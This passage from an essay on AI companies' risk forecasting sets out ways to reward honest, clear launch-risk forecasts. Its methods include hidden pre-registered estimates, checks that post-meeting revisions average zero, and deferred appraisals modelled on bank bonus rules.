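Measuring these qualities directly would leave less room for resentment. The company can check lateness from when the report arrived. To test clarity, it could ask each member of the launch team to write down the risk stated in the report. If the forecaster wrote 12%, everyone should write 12%, but if the forecaster wrote "some risk of misuse", the answers might range from 2% to 30% and the forecaster would get a poor mark. The test would not catch a forecaster who clearly stated a false estimate of 3%.

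The company could also collect feedback before the client knows the result. The forecaster would first send the launch team a plan listing the questions, the tests and the delivery date, and the team would rate how well the plan fitted its decision. The team could not mark the forecaster down for an unwelcome conclusion, because the forecaster would not have reached one yet. However, the team might dislike a plan for including a test that the model could fail, and the rating would not cover the final report. There seems to be no published trial of either approach with risk forecasters.

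Existing practice offers more support for recording forecasts before discussion. OpenAI's researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, which showed that a team at an AI company can do this, but not that it makes forecasters more honest. In the running example, the forecaster would enter 12% in a log hidden from the launch team before meeting them. The forecaster could still revise the figure but would have to give a reason. This would distinguish a drop to 9% because the team had shown that most users were verified businesses from an unexplained drop to 6%.

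Over many forecasts, the log allows a further check. An honest forecaster who knew that meetings with launch teams usually bring good news would allow for it in advance, so the revisions after meetings should average about zero. They need not go up as often as down. In nine meetings out of ten, the forecaster might learn something mildly reassuring and go from 12% to 10%. In the tenth, the forecaster might learn of a serious flaw and go to 30%. The average change is

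(9 × (−2) + 1 × 18) / 10 = 0.

An auditor who only counted downward revisions would wrongly suspect this forecaster. But if the average revision stayed well below zero over dozens of launches, either the forecaster was slow to learn from experience or the meetings were pushing the estimates down. A forecaster who expected an audit could defeat the check by lowering the first entry too, so the check works best when the forecaster makes that entry before knowing what the launch team wants.

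Finally, the company could postpone the rating until more is known. Banks do this with bonuses. Under its 2009 standards, the FSB expects them to hold back 40 to 60% of variable pay for senior executives and other staff whose actions materially affect the bank's risks, usually for at least three years. If the business does badly in that time, the bank is expected to cancel the unpaid part. An AI company could similarly hold back part of a forecaster's appraisal, or ask the launch team for its opinion a year after the release instead of the week after.

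Delaying the review helps only if the client also stops punishing warnings. With the ratings assumed earlier, a forecaster who cares only about the score will warn only when the risk is above 50%, even if the review comes late enough to include every disaster. If the client took off only half a point for a warning, that threshold would fall to 12.5% with a late review and 31% with an early review that caught 40% of disasters.

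Waiting also has practical limits, because AI companies may replace a model within months. After three years, the launch team may have broken up, the forecaster may work elsewhere, and nobody may remember what the warning was about.
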